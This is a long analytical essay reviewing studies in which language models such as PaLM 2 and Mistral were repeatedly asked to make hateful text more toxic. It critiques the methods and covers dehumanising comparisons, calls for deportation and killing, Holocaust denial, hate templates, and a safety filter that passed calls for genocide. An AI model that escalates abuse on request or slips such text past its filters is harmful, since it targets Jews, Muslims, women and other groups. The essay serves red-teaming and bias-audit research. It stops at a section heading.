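A test that uses only direct requests can't show how much gradual escalation adds, because it has no escalating conversations for comparison. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes one such benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which put single questions about terrorist misuse to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. It allowed no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

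Researchers could find out whether gradual escalation helps get hateful text past refusals by choosing a level of severity and trying to reach it in three ways: with a batch of direct requests, with a chain of escalating requests sent separately, as in the audit, and with the same chain sent as one conversation. Each method would get the same number of attempts. If the direct requests reached that level as often as the separately sent chain, escalating gradually would not have helped. If the single conversation reached it more often than the separately sent chain, the most likely reason would be that the model could see its own earlier answers.

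## The kinds of harm in the escalated text

The chains produced more than 1.3 million texts, too many for Dutta and colleagues to read. They hired no outside annotators, to spare them the material, and one social scientist with a decade of experience in toxicity research did all the reading. For the rest, the team counted words and, in one case, used a model judge, a language model that labels texts in place of people. They never sorted the whole collection by kind of harm. Their work therefore shows which kinds of abuse turned up but gives frequencies for only a few, each measured in a different way.

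Any count of texts also includes repeats. A model could add to its last answer instead of replacing it, so a sentence written at step two might still be there at step six and count five times.

### Stereotypes and dehumanisation

Many of the texts repeat stereotypes of laziness, greed, violence or terrorism. To look for such associations across the collection, the researchers trained a word embedding, which gives each word a list of 100 numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Words for terrorism ended up close to "Muslims", and words for greed and parasites ended up close to "Jews".

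Closeness in an embedding is not a count, and it doesn't always reflect hostility. For example, the nearest neighbour of "women" was "men". FastText, the tool the researchers used, also represents words partly by fragments of two to four letters, which places words with similar spellings close together. That explains why "vermin" and "verminous" top the list of neighbours for "vermins", but not the rest of the list, which includes words for filth, infestation, pestilence and being less than human.

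Dehumanisation means describing people as less than human. Dutta and colleagues note that comparisons with vermin played a prominent role in the genocides of Jews in Nazi Germany and Tutsis in Rwanda. Several models compared groups to vermin, and others called a group a cancer or a plague, or accused its members of carrying disease. Unlike an insulting stereotype about laziness, a comparison with vermin can suggest killing without mentioning it, because everybody knows that people kill vermin.

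Of the eight models the researchers checked for a German word for "subhuman" that the Nazis applied to Jews and others, only PaLM 2 used it in the chains. When asked for a sentence containing the word, Mistral, Tulu and Alpaca each produced an accurate one about Nazi ideology, so these three could use the word but didn't in the chains. The researchers wonder whether PaLM 2 was trained on more Nazi-sympathising text or simply had a richer vocabulary because it was much larger, but outsiders would need Google's training data to find out.

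### Calls to remove rights, deport and kill

Other texts call for action against a group. The five words that most often followed "should not be allowed to" and "should not be able to" were "vote", "marry", "adopt", "live" and "transition". Typical texts say that women should not be allowed to vote or that LGBTQ people should not be allowed to marry. "Live" is ambiguous, since it could mean living in a country or being alive, and a list of single words can't show which.

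Deportation was another frequent theme, often along with a wall to keep people from returning. Some texts called for segregation or camps, and others for killing, including killing disabled people in the name of euthanasia. Texts about women also encouraged sexual violence.

The researchers found that every word in a set signalling dangerous speech was more frequent in their collection than in ToxiGen. This is a weak result, because ToxiGen focuses on subtle prejudice. Half of ToxiGen is also harmless, and if the comparison included that half, this alone could make such a word seem up to twice as frequent in their collection.

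Their main measure of incitement counts necessity modals, which are verbs that express obligation, such as "should" and "must". It has two parts. First comes the share of texts that contain at least one of four modals. The researchers then collected the five words after each modal and displayed the most frequent verbs and adjectives among them, where a word for mass killing was prominent. The first part gives these figures:

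| Model | Texts with a necessity modal |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 73.06% |
| PaLM 2 | 65.39% |
| Tulu | 42.70% |
| Zephyr | 36.93% |
| Guanaco | 29.97% |
| Vicuna | 22.50% |
| Alpaca | 20.34% |

These percentages are only a rough sign of incitement, because they leave out the five words that follow. A text calling for a group to be killed counts the same as one calling for it to pay more tax. Even a plea for tolerance can count, since Dutta and colleagues print a PaLM 2 disclaimer saying readers "should" be more tolerant, and that word is enough under the main paper's definition. Their appendix gives a narrower definition, in which "be" has to follow the modal, as in "should be deported". The same 65.39% appears with both definitions, so it is unclear which one produced it.

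The measure also misses a good deal of harmful text that contains no modal, such as a direct command to attack someone or a statement that some group doesn't deserve to live.

Longer texts are more likely to contain a modal, which complicates the comparison between models. If one sentence in ten contained a modal, regardless of which model wrote it, a three-sentence text would contain at least one 27% of the time, and a ten-sentence text 65% of the time. Alpaca's figure may be low because it incited less or because its texts were shorter. PaLM 2's figure also leaves out every text that Google's filter blocked. A fairer measure would be the share of sentences that call for a specific harm, with people checking a sample from each model.

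### Slurs and templates for abuse

The team searched the output of PaLM 2, Mistral and Tulu for five common slurs, aimed at Black, Jewish, gay, lesbian and trans people. They report only each slur's percentile rank, which is the share of distinct words in a model's output that are less frequent than the slur. The slur against Black people had almost the same rank in all three models, while the ranks of the other four varied between models.

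Percentile ranks allow comparisons between collections of different sizes, but they are a poor guide to how many texts contain a slur. In any large body of text, most distinct words appear only a few times, so a slur could rank above 90% of them and still be rare.

Several models also produced what the researchers call recipes for hate. Some texts from PaLM 2 and Mistral are attacks with blanks for the insults, and one from Mistral also has a blank for a group. Texts from Tulu and Alpaca give general advice on making a message more hateful, and Alpaca's output includes an instruction to submit the finished work through the proper channel. The researchers treat these recipes as a separate danger because a template can be used against any group.

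Some of this text has less alarming explanations. A model may leave a blank in place of a slur because its training discouraged the word but not the sentence around it. Alpaca's instruction to submit the work probably imitates the end of a homework assignment. These explanations don't make the templates harmless, but they suggest that auditors should count templates separately from finished attacks. The researchers give examples of templates but no count.

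### Denial and distortion of the Holocaust

Some texts deny that the Holocaust happened, and others blame it on Jews. To estimate how common this was, the researchers used Mistral to classify whether each of 10,484 texts containing the word "Holocaust" misrepresented the event. They treated this as textual entailment, a standard task in which a program determines whether one text implies a given statement. Mistral classified 94.9% of the texts, about 9,950, as misrepresentations. The social scientist then read 200 random cases, and the results agreed with Mistral's.

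The figure is believable, given what the models were asked to write. But the researchers don't publish the statement that Mistral tested or say how many of the 200 cases it and the reader agreed on. Mistral was also one of the models whose output is in the collection, so it may have judged its own texts. Even if all 200 cases were labelled correctly, random sampling would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

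The 94.9% applies only to texts that use the word "Holocaust", which make up about 0.8% of the collection if the researchers searched all of it. A text can deny the gas chambers without using the word. The other 535 or so texts that use it may also be harmful, since a text can call for another Holocaust without misrepresenting the one that happened.

### Disclaimers and hatred in someone else's mouth

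PaLM 2 sometimes followed an attack with a reminder that stereotypes are harmful. Dutta and colleagues call this "tobacco kills", after the warnings on cigarette packets. To see how often this happened in the worst material, they took 300 of PaLM 2's texts that contained any of five words or phrases for killing, 100 each from chains that began with religions, nationalities and ethnic groups. They found no disclaimer in 80.3% of these texts (241) and a disclaimer or criticism in 15.3% (46). In the other 4.3% (13), PaLM 2 attributed the hatred to another group, which the researchers call passive toxicity. Disclaimers could be more or less common in milder texts, which this sample was not chosen to represent.

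A disclaimer may matter to someone who comes across the whole text without having asked for it, but in these chains the reader is the person who requested the abuse and can delete the last two sentences before posting the rest. The disclaimer does suggest that PaLM 2's training had linked such text with disapproval, though not strongly enough to prevent it.

Published rules for judging model output give disclaimers little weight in cases like this. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that develops standard tests for AI. The benchmark's rules accept a disclaimer as a remedy for unqualified medical, legal, financial or electoral advice, but don't extend this to hate. That seems right, because a warning to consult a doctor changes how a sensible reader uses medical advice, while readers can already tell that a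 call for murder is hostile.

Text that attributes hatred to somebody else is harder to judge. A history lesson has to report what Nazi propaganda claimed, and the benchmark allows hateful viewpoints in educational material that respects the victims. PaLM 2's passive toxicity differs from such reporting. In the published example, the model accuses one group of a long list of prejudices and spells some of them out. Inventing the attribution can make a text worse. If the model falsely wrote that Norlanders consider their neighbours to be rats, it would smear the Norlanders as well as insult the neighbours.

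Fiction raises a similar problem. When the researchers gave Mistral one of PaLM 2's texts and asked for a story on its theme, it wrote about a king who believes that a perfect society requires getting rid of everyone unlike himself. The MLCommons rules let a character say things that a chatbot may not say in conversation, so the king's opinions might be acceptable. But one sentence in the story describes a group as inferior without attributing the view to the king, and a rule about characters doesn't obviously cover the narrator.

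### How the texts fit current categories

MLCommons sorts harmful responses into 12 hazards, and two of them, hate and violent crimes, cover most of what the chains produced. A response counts as hate if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. The violent crimes category covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes such as genocide and hate-motivated violence.

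OpenAI's *Moderations* lists 13 categories, including hate against protected groups, harassment of any target, and a threatening version of each for text that also involves violence or serious harm. Google's Gemini filters have one category for hate speech and one for harassment, while its PaLM filters had "derogatory", "toxic" and "violent". Google's definitions vary from page to page. The Gemini API guide describes hate speech as promoting violence or inciting hatred, but Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also includes content that attacks or demeans people.

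The table places each kind of text according to these definitions. The classifiers themselves may behave differently.

| Kind of text | MLCommons | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotype | Hate, if demeaning | Hate | Hate speech on the broader definition |
| Comparison with vermin or disease | Hate | Hate | Hate speech |
| Demand to remove rights or deport | Hate, if demeaning | Probably hate | Probably hate speech |
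| Call to kill members of an identity group | Violent crimes, usually also hate | Threatening hate | Hate speech |
| Slur against an identity group | Hate | Hate | Hate speech |
| Holocaust denial | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Comparison of a party's supporters with vermin | Allowed | Harassment | Depends on the definition |
| Template with blanks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The gaps are clearest for political groups. Chains that began with American parties produced accusations of terrible crimes against the supporters of both, and calls for their elimination. One about vegans produced a call to lock them up and make them eat meat. MLCommons explicitly allows responses that demean or dehumanise people for their political affiliation. Comparing a party's supporters to vermin would therefore not violate its rule on hate, though a call to kill them would still violate its rule on violent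 crimes.

There is good reason to allow harsh political speech, since people choose their parties and need to be able to attack them. The case for allowing dehumanisation is weaker, because political groups, like ethnic groups, can be the target of dangerous speech in Benesch's sense.

Two of Google's pages define harassment differently. Under *Understand and configure safety settings*, it can target "an individual or identity", which might include a party's supporters. *Safety and content filters* limits harassment to comments about another individual, so an attack on millions of voters would be covered only if it counted as hate speech. Microsoft's list of group attributes is open-ended and could include political groups, but the definition doesn't make clear whether it does.

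Holocaust denial is unclear for a different reason. None of these definitions mentions it, and a flat statement that the Holocaust never happened contains no insult. Many people would still call it hateful because it implies that the survivors and their families are lying. A rater who looks only for demeaning language might not flag it, and MLCommons tells annotators to lean towards "benign" when a text is truly ambiguous. But annotators may use the request as context, and a request for more toxic text removes most of the ambiguity. Blaming Jews for the Holocaust is a simpler case because it accuses a whole people of a crime committed against them.

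Governments deport people lawfully, so a demand for deportation can sound like ordinary policy and doesn't necessarily encourage a crime. Whether it counts as hate depends on the reason given and on whether it targets people who broke immigration rules or everyone of a certain ancestry. A template is hard to classify because it may not demean anyone until somebody fills it in. It might count as help with threats or intimidation, which MLCommons lists among nonviolent crimes, but abusive writing is not always illegal.

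Microsoft's severity levels come closest to separating the kinds of harm in the chains. Stereotypes belong at "low", which the default filter lets through. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* puts demeaning language about identity groups at "medium" and endorsement of severe harm at "high". If the classifier follows these definitions, the filter blocks comparisons with vermin and calls for killing. But Microsoft lists discrimination at "low", so a calmly worded demand to take away a group's vote could pass the filter, although acting on it would do far more damage than most insults.

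Many of the texts belong in several categories. A paragraph may compare one group to vermin, say another should not be allowed to vote and call for killing a third. OpenAI returns a separate score for each category, which suits such texts. MLCommons annotators only have to decide whether a response violates any rule, not which one. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) raised the possibility of assigning test items to several hazards, which would have preserved more detail.

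Later users of the MLCommons categories have sometimes made them coarser. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that merges hate with defamation, so one label covers both the dehumanisation of a people and a false rumour about a named politician. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, assigns another dataset's "insult" category to hate, although an insult need not involve anyone's identity. Such groupings may be good enough for a filter that only has to block text, but a researcher studying whether a chain moved from insult to incitement would have to label stereotypes, dehumanisation, removal of rights and calls for violence separately at each step.

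## Which groups models add as targets, and what that says about bias

Many chains moved beyond the group they started with, but Dutta and colleagues found that PaLM 2's first answer was always about the starting group. Relative to the number of steps, PaLM 2 most often attacked Jews, women, Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people, Asians, immigrants, Chinese people, feminists and liberals.

Five of these ten groups (women, LGBTQ people, immigrants, feminists and liberals) are not religions, nationalities or ethnic groups, so no chain in the main study began with them. The other five gained little from being starting groups, because each starting group accounts for only 60 of the 75,960 runs (0.08%). That is far too few to explain why Muslims rank so high.

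PaLM 2's ranking covers only texts that got past Google's filter, so a group could rank high because the filter often missed attacks on it. Mistral 7B had no such filter, and its chains' eight most frequent targets were Jews, Muslims, Black people, women, LGBTQ people, immigrants, Mexicans and Asians, according to *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026). All of these groups except Mexicans are also in PaLM 2's top ten, so the filter probably didn't create the pattern.

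Both rankings favour groups that enter a chain early, though, since a model can carry an attack over from one step to the next.

### From added targets to bias

Dutta and colleagues write that the groups a model adds "shed light on the biases of the model". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. When asked for more toxic text, models attack some groups much more often than others.
2. The request doesn't determine which groups those are.
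3. The selection therefore comes from associations that the models learned in training.
4. These associations amount to bias against the groups.

The two rankings leave little doubt that the selection is skewed. It is harder to tell whether the request explains the skew, because the instruction told the models they could add groups. When the researchers removed that permission, PaLM 2 added fewer groups but didn't stop. They give no counts, so the size of the permission's effect is unknown. A fall from 80% of chains to 70% would mean the permission made little difference, while a fall to 5% would mean it caused most of the drift.

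Even then, the permission could explain only how many groups PaLM 2 added. It didn't specify any groups, so it can't explain why women and Jews came up so often. The demand for toxicity might explain that, because much of the hateful text on the web attacks these groups, and a model that has learned to imitate web text will tend to target them when asked for hateful text.

One of the chains without the permission supports this reading. It began with the Afema, an ethnic group that few English-speaking extremists are likely to have heard of. PaLM 2 then listed other groups as threats, and its text ended with a wish for a world safe for white people, whom the request had not mentioned. The text reads like white supremacist writing with an unfamiliar name inserted.

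Dutta and colleagues also trace the pattern to training data, so they would presumably accept much of this. Some of the association might come from efforts to make models safer. They say Google used Perspective's toxicity scores in training PaLM 2, and a model that learns from labelled examples of abuse also learns which groups those examples tend to mention.

The step from association to bias is the weakest. A historian of the far right, asked which groups extremists attack most, would give a list much like PaLM 2's top ten, and nobody would conclude that the historian was hostile to those groups. Asking a model to make a text as toxic as possible is similar to asking the historian that question. A model could respond using accurate information about prejudice and still treat everyone equally when summarising a CV or answering a medical question.

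A list of added targets therefore can't show whether a model acts on a prejudice or only knows about it. The output is still harmful in both cases, because readers who belong to the targeted groups get the abuse either way.

Comparing the first answers by continent is closer to a test of unequal treatment. Only Asia's list of distinctive words included terrorists. South America's included drug dealing, and Europe's leaned towards arrogance, drunkenness and xenophobia. The word for mass killing appeared only in the lists for Africa and Asia. All of these are insults, but the same request produced calls for extermination more often for some continents than for others.

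### What the word neighbours add

In the word embedding that Dutta and colleagues trained on the chains, "Jews" and "Muslims" are near hostile stereotypes, while the nearest neighbours of "Hindus", "Sikhs" and "Christians" are almost all names of other religious or non-religious groups. "Atheists" falls in between, with neighbours that include both names of other groups and several words for immorality.

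The contrast seems fairly stable. The neighbours in the researchers' April 2024 draft differ somewhat from those in the final version, but seven of the ten for "Jews" are the same.

Other groups are stereotyped too. "Women" is close to words for cooking, child-rearing and irrationality, "LGBT" to words for illness and perversion, and "disabled" to "burden" and a word for euthanasia. These prejudices are old, and those about women are quite dated, which led the researchers to ask how developers could give less weight to outdated beliefs when selecting training data.

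The embedding was trained from scratch on the chains, so its associations can't have come from other text. But the chains consist of abuse that the prompts requested. An embedding trained on novels about bank robbers would place "bank" close to "gun" whatever the novelists thought of banks, and in the same way, the associations in the chains don't necessarily show bias in the models.

The embedding also reflects ordinary knowledge. In the draft's longer table, the neighbours of "Jains" include "nonviolence", a central principle of their religion, even though the text came from requests for toxicity. Because the software used only the five words on either side of each word, groups that often appear together in lists become neighbours. "Blacks" is close to both "Jews" and "Muslims", probably because some sentences attack several groups at once.

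### Similarity across models

Dutta and colleagues link the similarity between models to algorithmic monoculture, the worry that systems built from similar data and methods will all fail the same people. For example, if ten employers use hiring programs that share a fault, all ten may wrongly reject the same applicant, who could have tried another employer if the programs' faults were unrelated.

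The researchers measured the resemblance with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They compared each pair of models' outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. PaLM 2's output was similar to every other model's, and most similar to Mistral's. Mistral's and Tulu's texts also had similar verbs and adjectives after "should" and "must".

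Much of this similarity would have arisen anyway, because every model received the same kind of request about the same groups. Even models with nothing else in common would have written about the same subject in the same tone. Comparing these texts with harmless text from the same models, or with hate written by people, would have helped show how much similarity is unusual.

The models are also closely related. Alpaca, Guanaco, Tulu, Vicuna and WizardLM are all derived from Meta's Llama models, and Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral. This makes the finding less surprising, and it means the ten models don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. The worry about a monoculture still stands, because shared ancestry is one way a monoculture arises.

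The overlap in targets is better evidence of monoculture than the similarity of the texts. PaLM 2 and Mistral came from different companies, yet seven of Mistral's eight most frequent targets are in PaLM 2's top ten. Full monoculture would also require the same people to get worse results when the models perform ordinary tasks. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) proposes comparing models' biases directly, rather than giving each model a separate fairness score.

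### Mental health groups in Mistral's chains

*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examines how often Mistral 7B targeted people with mental health conditions across all of its output, 190,599 texts from 15,401 chains. None of the starting stereotypes mentioned such a condition.

With no filter to cut them short, Mistral's chains averaged about 12.4 texts, compared with a mean depth of 5.1 for PaLM 2.

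A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, classified each text as toxic or non-toxic and listed the groups the text attacked. It marked only 240 texts, about one in 800, as non-toxic, including the refusals. Magu and colleagues then merged different names for the same group and searched the merged list for 390 mental health terms, most of them from an international classification of diseases and a Wikipedia list. This gave them 24,184 attacked entities, 195 of which they counted as mental health groups.

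They joined these entities into a network. An arrow runs from A to B if a text that attacks A comes immediately before one that attacks B, and it gets more weight each time this happens. Four measures describe an entity's place in the network:

- **Degree** reflects how many arrows connect it to other entities.
- **Closeness** is 1 divided by its average distance from the others. An entity at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from three others has an average distance of 2 and a closeness of 0.5.
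- **PageRank**, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, is the share of time that a random walker would spend there while following arrows and occasionally jumping elsewhere.
- **Betweenness** is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.

| Measure | Mental health entities, mean | Other entities, mean | Effect size (Cliff's delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, as number of arrows | about 129 | about 54 | 0.42 |
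| Closeness | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.26 |
| PageRank | 0.000083 | 0.000041 | 0.25 |
| Betweenness | 0.000010 | 0.000073 | 0.02 |

The researchers' tests suggest that the first three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they aren't necessarily large. For closeness, the Cliff's delta of 0.26 is a small effect by the usual conventions. It means that a randomly drawn mental health entity has higher closeness than a randomly drawn other entity about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Betweenness did not differ detectably (p = 0.49), so there is no evidence that mental health groups acted as bridges between other parts of the network more than other entities did.

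Magu and colleagues take the higher closeness to mean that chains reach mental health groups in fewer steps. But the closeness figures can't be based on plain step counts. The average entity has arrows to or from about 54 of the 24,183 others, so almost all of the rest are at least two steps away, and average closeness could hardly exceed 0.5. They probably treated frequent connections as shorter, although they don't specify this in the paper. If so, the result reflects both how strongly the groups are connected and how soon a chain reaches them.

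The comparison group's average is also pulled down by rare names, because most of the "other entities" are names that Mistral hardly ever produced. Before the final merging, the 2,500 most common names accounted for 92.4% of all mentions, and about 22,200 names made up the other 7.6%. An entity can therefore be well above this average and still be a minor target compared with Jews or women.

The comparison still has some value, because some of the 195 mental health entities are rare too. It shows that a typical mental health entity was better connected than a typical entry in a very long list of mostly obscure names. To test whether these groups were singled out, the researchers could compare them with entities that Mistral mentioned about as often, or with other health conditions. Much of this work is done, since they already had Llama label each entity by category.

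Mental health entities make up 0.8% of the network and carry about 2% of its total weight. That is two and a half times their share by number, but still a small part of the total.

Another possible explanation is that Mistral wrote lists. If one text attacks ten groups and the next also attacks ten, that single step can create up to 100 arrows, so names in long lists will look well connected even if they appear in few chains. Lists of diagnoses would also explain why a clustering algorithm put 59% of the mental health entities in one cluster, which is full of clinical labels such as panic disorder, dyslexia and dyscalculia.

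A second cluster, with 16% of the entities, contains general terms for mental illness. Several of these terms describe the same people in slightly different words. The researchers merged names by hand only among the 2,500 most common, so the count of 195 overstates the number of distinct groups.

Magu and colleagues describe these clusters as sinkholes from which a chain is unlikely to escape. The clustering alone doesn't show that escape is unlikely, because related names nearly always appear together, and nationalities would probably cluster too.

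Their last test measured whether Mistral's language became more stigmatising when mental health groups appeared. They used Llama to check for four signs of stigma in the first text of each chain and in the first text that attacked a mental health group. The share of attacked groups facing loss of status or discrimination was 70 percentage points higher in the later text, and the share facing labelling (being marked out as different) was 47 points higher. Separation into "us" and "them" rose by 3 points and negative stereotyping by about 1.

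However, text that mentions a mental health group usually comes later in the chain, after more requests to make it worse. The increase might have been just as large for any group introduced at the same step. Comparing it with text that first mentions Muslims or immigrants at step six would separate the effect of the group from the effect of the step.

### An audit that needs no toxic output

All of this evidence depends on models that write abuse when asked. For models that refuse, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues propose taking a hostile statement, hiding the name of the group, and measuring how strongly the remaining words point the model towards each group on a fixed list.

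The measure is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the descriptive words, and the result is the probability that the model gives to a group. Suppose a statement has two descriptive words. The model gives a group a probability of 10% with both words hidden, 20% with only the first visible, 30% with only the second visible, and 50% with both visible. Revealing the first word adds 10 points if the second is hidden and 20 if the second is visible, so the first word's Shapley value is the average, 15 points. The second word's Shapley value is 25 points, and the two values add up to the full rise of 40 points.

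With more words, the method averages over every order in which they could appear. The researchers then take the mean value per word for each group, a(g), and convert these means into shares that add up to 1:

share of group g = exp(a(g)) / sum of exp(a) over all groups

They average each group's share over all the statements, which they call probes. If no group attracted more hostility than another, each of n groups would have a share of 1/n. The overall bias score measures the distance from that even split:

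score = sum over groups of share × ln(share / (1/n))

With four groups and shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 0.4 × ln(1.6) + 3 × 0.2 × ln(0.8), or about 0.188 − 0.134 = 0.054. An even split scores 0. If one group had a share of 1, the score would be ln 4, or about 1.386.

No model could score anywhere near the maximum of 1.386. The paper states that Shapley values lie between 0 and 1, so the largest share can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest. This limits the score to about 0.12, however many groups there are, and a score of 0.054 is almost half of that. The scores can therefore rank models, but their size has little meaning by itself.

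The audit used 1,000 probes. A hundred came from the escalation chains, ten for each of ten groups, with men and white people included for contrast. The other 900 came from Social Bias Frames, an earlier collection of stereotypes, with 50 for each of 18 groups. The researchers tested five open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Gemma 2.

The five models ranked in the same order on both sets of probes, with Llama 3 scoring lowest. Jews were among the three groups with the highest shares in four of the five models. In the Llama family, the newer model had the lower overall score, but Gemma 2 had much higher shares for both Jews and Muslims than the original Gemma.

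The rankings of groups were strongly correlated between Llama 2 and Llama 3 but negatively correlated between Llama 2 and Gemma, so groups with high shares in Llama 2 tended to have low shares in Gemma. This counts against a simple account of monoculture, at least on this measure.

### What a high or low score means

The researchers checked their method on the word "Holocaust", and Llama 3 correctly linked it most strongly to Jews. This shows that the method detects associations, but also that an association can be plain historical knowledge. The objection to inferring bias from added targets therefore also applies to inferring it from associations.

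The design answers part of that objection because each set has the same number of probes for every group it covers. A model that only knew which stereotype belongs to which group, and knew them all equally well, would give each group a high share on its own probes and a low share on the rest. The ten groups in the smaller set would then all have the same average share. If one group's average is high, the model must either be assigning it hostile descriptions meant for other groups or know its stereotypes unusually well. The first would be evidence of bias.

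But the same averaging means that a low score doesn't show that a model is free of stereotypes. For example, a model could be given four probes, each aimed at a different one of four groups, and give the intended target 0.4 every time and the others 0.2 each. Each group would average 0.25 and the bias score would be 0, even though the model had matched every stereotype to its usual victim. Llama 3 may have scored lowest because its associations are weak or because they are evenly spread, and the overall score doesn't show which.

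Friendly and neutral probes would help too. If "Jews" also had a high share for statements about punctuality or fondness for music, the model might just be reacting strongly to that name, regardless of the statement's content.

It is also unclear how precise the shares are. The paper includes a formula for the number of probes needed to reach a given accuracy. With ten groups and 100 probes, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that each share is within about 0.17 of its true value, which is a wide margin given that an even split would give each group 0.10. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the formula allows for shares anywhere between 0 and 1. The agreement between the two sets of probes, a correlation of 0.90, is reassuring, but it is based on only five models.

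### From associations to behaviour

Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues suggest that Gemma could be a safer choice than Llama 2 for social science research involving Muslims. This advice depends on attribution scores predicting how models behave in such research, which the paper doesn't test.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) uses separate tests for a model's associations and its decisions, on the grounds that implicit bias is mainly a concern if it affects what a system decides.

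Results from newer models suggest that a model's results on one kind of bias test are a poor predictor of its results on another. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks that used the same identity groups. They counted how often a model refused and how often its answers matched a stereotype, where 50% would mean no preference. In one task the model had to choose between two groups for a job or resource, and in another it had to complete a sentence about a group.

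| Model | Task | Refused | Stereotypical share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | Choosing between groups | 16.1% | 98.0% |
| Average of seven | Completing a sentence | 9.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Choosing between groups | 22.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Completing a sentence | 1.6% | 57.4% |

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that a model's measured bias can change a great deal with the task, even when the groups stay the same. They go further and conclude that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias and reproduce them when it isn't. Their main example, GPT-5.4-mini, doesn't fit that description well. It refused more often on the obvious task, but it chose the stereotype whenever it answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits better, since only 15.6% of its answers were stereotypical when it had to judge which of two scenarios was more plausible.

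Some of their tasks also fail to separate knowledge from preference. One prompt asks which caste fits a sentence about a person who "was considered" pure. The scoring treats "Brahmin" as a stereotypical answer, but it is also an accurate answer about how the caste system has ranked people. The refusal rates are more telling. When only the tone of the description changed, the models refused 8.7% of caste prompts with negative descriptions and 1.0% of those with positive ones. Safety training seems to have taught them to avoid insulting low-status groups more than to avoid flattering high-status ones.

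The cleanest way to isolate bias in a model's behaviour is to give it a task with a known right answer and change only the name. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tests 16 open models this way, using sentences that contain all the evidence needed. For example, if a country can't support its funding claims when its partners ask for proof, the right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. Knowing a stereotype about Algeria doesn't justify a worse rating, because the stereotype has no bearing on the answer.

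Across 1.9 billion data points, the names shifted the models' predictions, which were more favourable for Western and wealthier countries than for countries in the Global South. Models trained to follow instructions showed less bias than base models, and larger models showed more than smaller ones. The scores are relative to the spread among countries on each sentence, so they show a consistent preference but not how often a label changed.

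The study covers countries, politicians and companies, so it can't confirm that models treat Jews, Muslims or women worse in ordinary work. But its result for countries resembles PaLM 2's first answers, in which the word for mass killing stood out for Africa and Asia but not for Europe or North America. The models and tasks were different, and nobody had asked for hostility.

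## What a safety rating measures and what the filter let through

Google's filter decided which of PaLM 2's answers the researchers saw. With each answer that it let through, PaLM 2 returned what Google called safety feedback, which rated the request and answer together in six categories. Google's guide to the PaLM API defines them:

- **Derogatory:** negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes.
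- **Toxic:** rude, disrespectful or profane content.
- **Violent:** depictions of violence against a person or group, or gore.
- **Dangerous:** content that promotes, facilitates or encourages harmful acts.
- **Sexual:** references to sexual acts, or other lewd content.
- **Medical:** anything about medical topics.

The filter gave each category one of four levels, from negligible to high, which Gemini's filter still uses. Developers could set a separate threshold for each category. Dutta and colleagues chose "high" for all six, the weakest setting that still blocks anything. When the filter blocked a text, it returned only the ratings that caused the block.

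### A result that could not have been different

The filter blocked any text rated "high" in any category, so a text could enter the collection only if all six of its ratings were "medium" or lower. The 2024 paper reports that PaLM 2 rated none of the toxic texts "high" until the last one in a chain, which the filter blocked, and calls this a catastrophic safety failure. But the absence of "high" ratings before the last text follows from the filter's rule, and would hold whether or not the texts were toxic.

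The main finding is the severity of the texts that got through the filter. Their content matters more than their ratings for judging severity, and even a non-expert can see that a call to exterminate a religious group is severe.

Each chain had at most one block and the mean depth was 5.1, so the filter stopped at most about one exchange in six. If nearly all of these exchanges were unsafe, as the instruction makes likely, its recall at this setting was also at most about one in six.

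### What passed, and how it was rated

In a longer draft, Dutta and colleagues print many passages with their ratings. This selection describes each passage by kind:

| Content of the passage | Derogatory | Toxic | Violent | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for the extermination of Jews | Low | Low | Medium | Negligible |
| Calls for liberals to be sent to gas chambers | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
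| Compares Democrats to vermin and calls for their eradication | Low | Low | Low | Negligible |
| Describes women as inferior and says they should not work or vote | Low | Low | Low | Negligible |
| Describes feminists as a hate group that wants to destroy men | Medium | Low | Medium | Negligible |
| Accuses universities of favouring Chinese applicants | Low | Negligible | Low | Negligible |

The accusation about universities got the same "derogatory" rating as the call to exterminate Jews, and the passage about feminists got a higher rating. Some of these passages are excerpts, while the ratings apply to the whole text and the request, so the comparisons are rough. They still suggest that the filter was poor at distinguishing a grievance from a call for genocide.

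The 2024 paper adds that nearly 80% of the texts were not rated as dangerous by PaLM 2. Danger is only one of six categories, so these texts could still be rated "medium" for violence. "Not dangerous" probably means "negligible", because 33 of the 46 rated passages in the draft (72%) have that rating for danger and the other 13 have "low". The danger category covers encouragement of harmful acts, so "negligible" is plainly wrong for a call to kill people. It may be right for an insult that urges nothing, so the 80% is not an error rate.

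### Probability and severity

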